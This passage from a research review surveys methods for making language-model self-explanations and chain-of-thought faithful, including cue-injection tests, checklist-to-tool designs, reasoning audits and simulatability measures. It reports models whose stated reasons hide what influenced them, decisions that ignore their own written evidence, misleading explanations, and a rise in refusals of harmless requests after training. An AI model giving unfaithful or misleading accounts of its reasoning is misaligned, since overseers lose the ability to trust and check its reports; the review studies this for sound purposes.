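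A remaining weakness is that Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential only once, using the untrained model. Training can also change how a model answers, so an insertion that used to flip its answer may no longer do so. The researchers acknowledge that phi may have risen partly because the models' answers drifted towards the old labels.

### Explanations to imitate and rules to follow

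Researchers can also construct explanations for a model to imitate. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, blanked out each word of a short text in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's label fell. The word whose removal caused the largest drop became the explanation. The model learned to name that word, to blank it out, or to replace it to change the label. An explanation counted as faithful if making the corresponding change to the text flipped the label.

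Training raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type. When a model with 7 billion parameters had to name the word that decided the label in a sentiment task, its share rose from 12% to 30%. That is still low, but the constructed explanations scored only 34%, presumably because a single word often doesn't decide the label. Models trained on one type of explanation also improved at the others, so they probably learned more than a format.

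Training for faithful reasoning also works on much larger models. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models with up to 235 billion parameters in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A model answers a two-option question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and a second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to make the cue's influence clear, then trains on the rewritten version. This raised the second model's score by about 35 points on a measure that combines how often it detected a cue's influence with how often it correctly ruled one out.

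The improvement was only about 2 points when the question was changed in a more ordinary way, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. It also didn't extend to cues that argued against an option. An exception trace is more like the ordinary content of a question than a planted opinion, so the 2-point figure may be the better guide to how much this training would help a coding agent.

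In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe its general rules instead of explaining single answers. Llama-3.1-8B stated how it handles a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately responded to requests of that type. A jury of models scored whether each response fitted the stated rule. The researchers then trained the model to make its stated rules fit its responses, its responses fit its stated rules, or both.

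To test the rules, another model read them and wrote requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these before training and 92% after its rules were trained to fit its responses. When the responses were trained to fit the rules instead, the share of successful attacks on a set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from 1% to 10%.

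A model can easily be consistent if its rule excludes nothing. Pres and colleagues found that models tended to end up with "be safe" as their rule for every situation. To counter this, they required each rule to state what the model will refuse, what it will produce and under what conditions. They also chose judges with conflicting ethical views, who would disagree about a vague rule. A coding agent could similarly end up with "I follow good engineering practice". Even a precise and accurate rule, such as "I ask when a request doesn't cover missing data", would not show whether missing data triggered a particular question.

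### Making the choice depend on the written evidence

Many developers have a model fill in a checklist or similar structure before it decides, hoping that the decision will follow from it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks where a fixed calculation leads from the structure to the decision. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking items on a weighted checklist true or false and then giving a score. The researchers changed some marks and asked for the score again. They knew what score a model that relied on its checklist should give, because they could calculate it from the new marks.

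The table shows averages for 12 models. The last column requires the decision to fit the structure both before and after the edit.

| Task | Decision fits the original structure | Decision fits before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer from a checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Check a claim from answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Check a statement with a database query | 29% | 22% |
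| Predict a program's output from its intermediate values | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the biggest gap. Its predictions of program output were consistent with its own intermediate values 74% of the time, but were consistent both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. It could probably work out the output directly from the code, so it didn't need the values it had written down.

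Somov and colleagues then had the model pass its checklist to a tool, which calculated the score. Across eight models and four tasks, the gap fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. The main exceptions were small models, which had trouble copying the checklist into the tool call. Stronger instructions worked much less well. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the structure as the ultimate truth raised its result on chemistry grading from 52% to 63% but lowered it on claim checking from 31% to 21%. Training it to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the grading result to 73%. On claim checking, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but did not make the model better at following edits.

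The tool's success is less surprising than it sounds, because the model only has to copy what is in front of it. Its success also doesn't show why the models ignored the edits before. They may have bypassed the structure or just miscalculated, and the tool prevents both. But the design does guarantee that the decision comes from the contents of the tool call, by a rule anyone can inspect, as in an AgentSpeak program.

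The guarantee does not cover how those contents got there. Suppose the export agent has to enter the name of the faulty file in a form, and the software lets it edit only that file. The log then shows that the agent edited the export file because the form named it. But the agent may have entered that name because it came first in the folder listing. A stricter design would have a fresh copy of the model write the edit after seeing only the cited evidence. Uncited items could then affect the edit only by influencing which evidence the agent cited, but that choice would still need its own explanation.

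### Auditing the reasons before acting

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its reasoning before it commits to an answer. It writes four lines of reasoning in different styles and selects two of them to audit. The audit looks for six kinds of fault, such as a missing assumption or a circular argument. The agent repairs only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, for up to ten rounds. In one example, the agent had guessed the seating capacity of an arena from the size of similar arenas, and the audit led it to replace the guess with a figure from a source.

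With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the final reasoning contained an average of 0.37 faults, compared with 1.98 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The auditor found no faults in 81% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary reasoning. However, the same auditing procedure both repaired and scored the reasoning, so the reasoning had already been revised to meet the criteria used to score it. The auditor also relies on the same underlying model as the agent and may miss the same faults.

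Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available evidence supports it. The audit therefore helps prevent citation errors but provides little evidence of what influenced the agent. If a guess led the agent to its answer and the repair replaces that guess with a proper source, the reasoning is better supported but no longer shows how the agent reached the answer. The experiment gives some reason for concern, because repairs changed the reasoning much more than the answers. The agent got 44.0% of the HotpotQA answers exactly right without the repair step and 43.7% with it.

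### Predicting what the model will do

To judge whether an explanation has improved, several researchers ask whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this by comparing the accuracy of predictions with and without the explanation:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

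Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of an observer's prediction error that an explanation removes. If the observer predicts 70% of answers correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means the explanation made the observer's predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on two-option questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five observer models, some of them among the 18, had to predict each tested model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. The NSG was positive for every model, between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even stronger models. This is good evidence that models have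 some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

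NSG can also distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in explanation. In the study by Pres and colleagues, training the rules to fit the responses raised NSG from −0.09 to 0.81. Training the responses to fit the rules produced a safer model, but its NSG was −0.29, so its rules were a poor guide to what it would refuse.

People may benefit much less from self-explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 participants predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Strong model judges gained about 15 points and weak ones about 30, though some of that gain may come from a greater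 willingness to guess. Some explanations misled people with a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the follow-up question. A reviewer who feels that she understands the export agent after reading its justification may likewise be little better at predicting what it will do.

An explanation can help a reader predict an agent's behavior without correctly identifying what triggered it. From the agent's remark about the `KeyError`, a reader might correctly predict that the agent would also handle a missing phone number. But she might wrongly predict that it would have edited a different file without the exception trace, when the user's report was enough to lead it to the same file.

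### Asking the model what would have changed its mind

An agent could make such a prediction itself, for instance that it would have edited another file if the trace had pointed there. This gives a tester a specific change to try. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to label film reviews and pairs of statements, with two possible labels for each, and then to edit each text as little as possible so that their own label would change. The edits succeeded between 3% and 96.5% of the time, depending mostly on the size of the model. Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

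A model can pass this test without much self-knowledge. If it changes "dull" to "engaging" in a film review, nearly any competent classifier will change its label, whatever led the model to its first answer. Prompting can also make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. When the researchers had models list the decisive words before editing, the edits more closely matched the evidence human annotators had marked, but they did not flip the label more consistently. It is therefore best to treat an agent's counterfactual as a suggestion for a removal test.

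### What would disprove a claim about the model's internals

A more ambitious claim is that a model explains an answer using the same internal information that produced it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for such claims. In its experiments, adding a sentence that said an expert had chosen a particular wrong option raised the rate at which three small models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Two of the models attributed their answer to the expert in under 2% of cases, and the third did so in 6.4%. The omission alone doesn't show whether the statement about the expert played any part in producing the explanation, since a model could use it without mentioning it.

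Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the models' activations that encoded which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, this direction identified that option almost perfectly. Erasing it measurably shifted the probabilities of the explanation's next word, but only by about 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself did. This looks like evidence that the explanation used the cue.

The proposed standard requires a control that goes through the same procedure without the relevant information. Here, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that identified the expert's choice, fitted a new direction to them and erased that one instead. If $\theta$ is the effect of the real direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of the scrambled one, the ratio

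$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

has to be below 0.5, with the upper end of its 95% interval below that limit too. The scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed. An easier control, a random direction with the typical statistics of the model's activations, would have let it pass.

Failing the test leaves the claim unestablished but doesn't disprove it, because the explanation could use the cue in a way the experiment missed. Passing isn't conclusive either. A fourth model passed on one of the measures, but the edits along its real direction were about 3 and 12 times as large as those along the two control directions, which could explain the result. The steering experiments on tool calls also had a weak control, a vector from an unrelated task. A vector fitted to scrambled labels for calls and non-calls would have been a stricter comparison.

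### From single answers to long runs

Nobody has shown that any of these methods makes an agent's justifications faithful over a long run. Cheah and colleagues, Pres and colleagues, and Eftekharizadeh studied models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Doi and colleagues studied models with at most 13 billion. Hase and Potts, Mayne and colleagues, and Kalyvas and colleagues included larger models, but only on questions with two possible answers. Somov and colleagues needed tasks in which every edit implies one correct decision, and most choices in software development aren't like that. Yuan and colleagues want to stop unsupported beliefs from building up over a long run, but they tested their agent on factual questions, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

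Training the export agent with the reward for matching influence and mention would take far more computation. Cheah and colleagues turned off the models' randomness when they labelled an insertion, so they needed only two answers. An agent that works with randomness on needs repeated runs. If the context had 30 entries and the agent ran 20 times with each one removed, labelling the influences on a single edit would take 600 runs, and training needs thousands of examples.

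The reward could also discourage good justifications. In the earlier example, either the exception trace or the user's mention of the export file was enough to trigger the edit, so removing one signal at a time would probably label both as not influential. The agent would then earn the most reward by citing neither, and training would teach it to omit both, even though together they account for nearly all of the edits. Removing such signals together would avoid this, but someone would first have to identify them.
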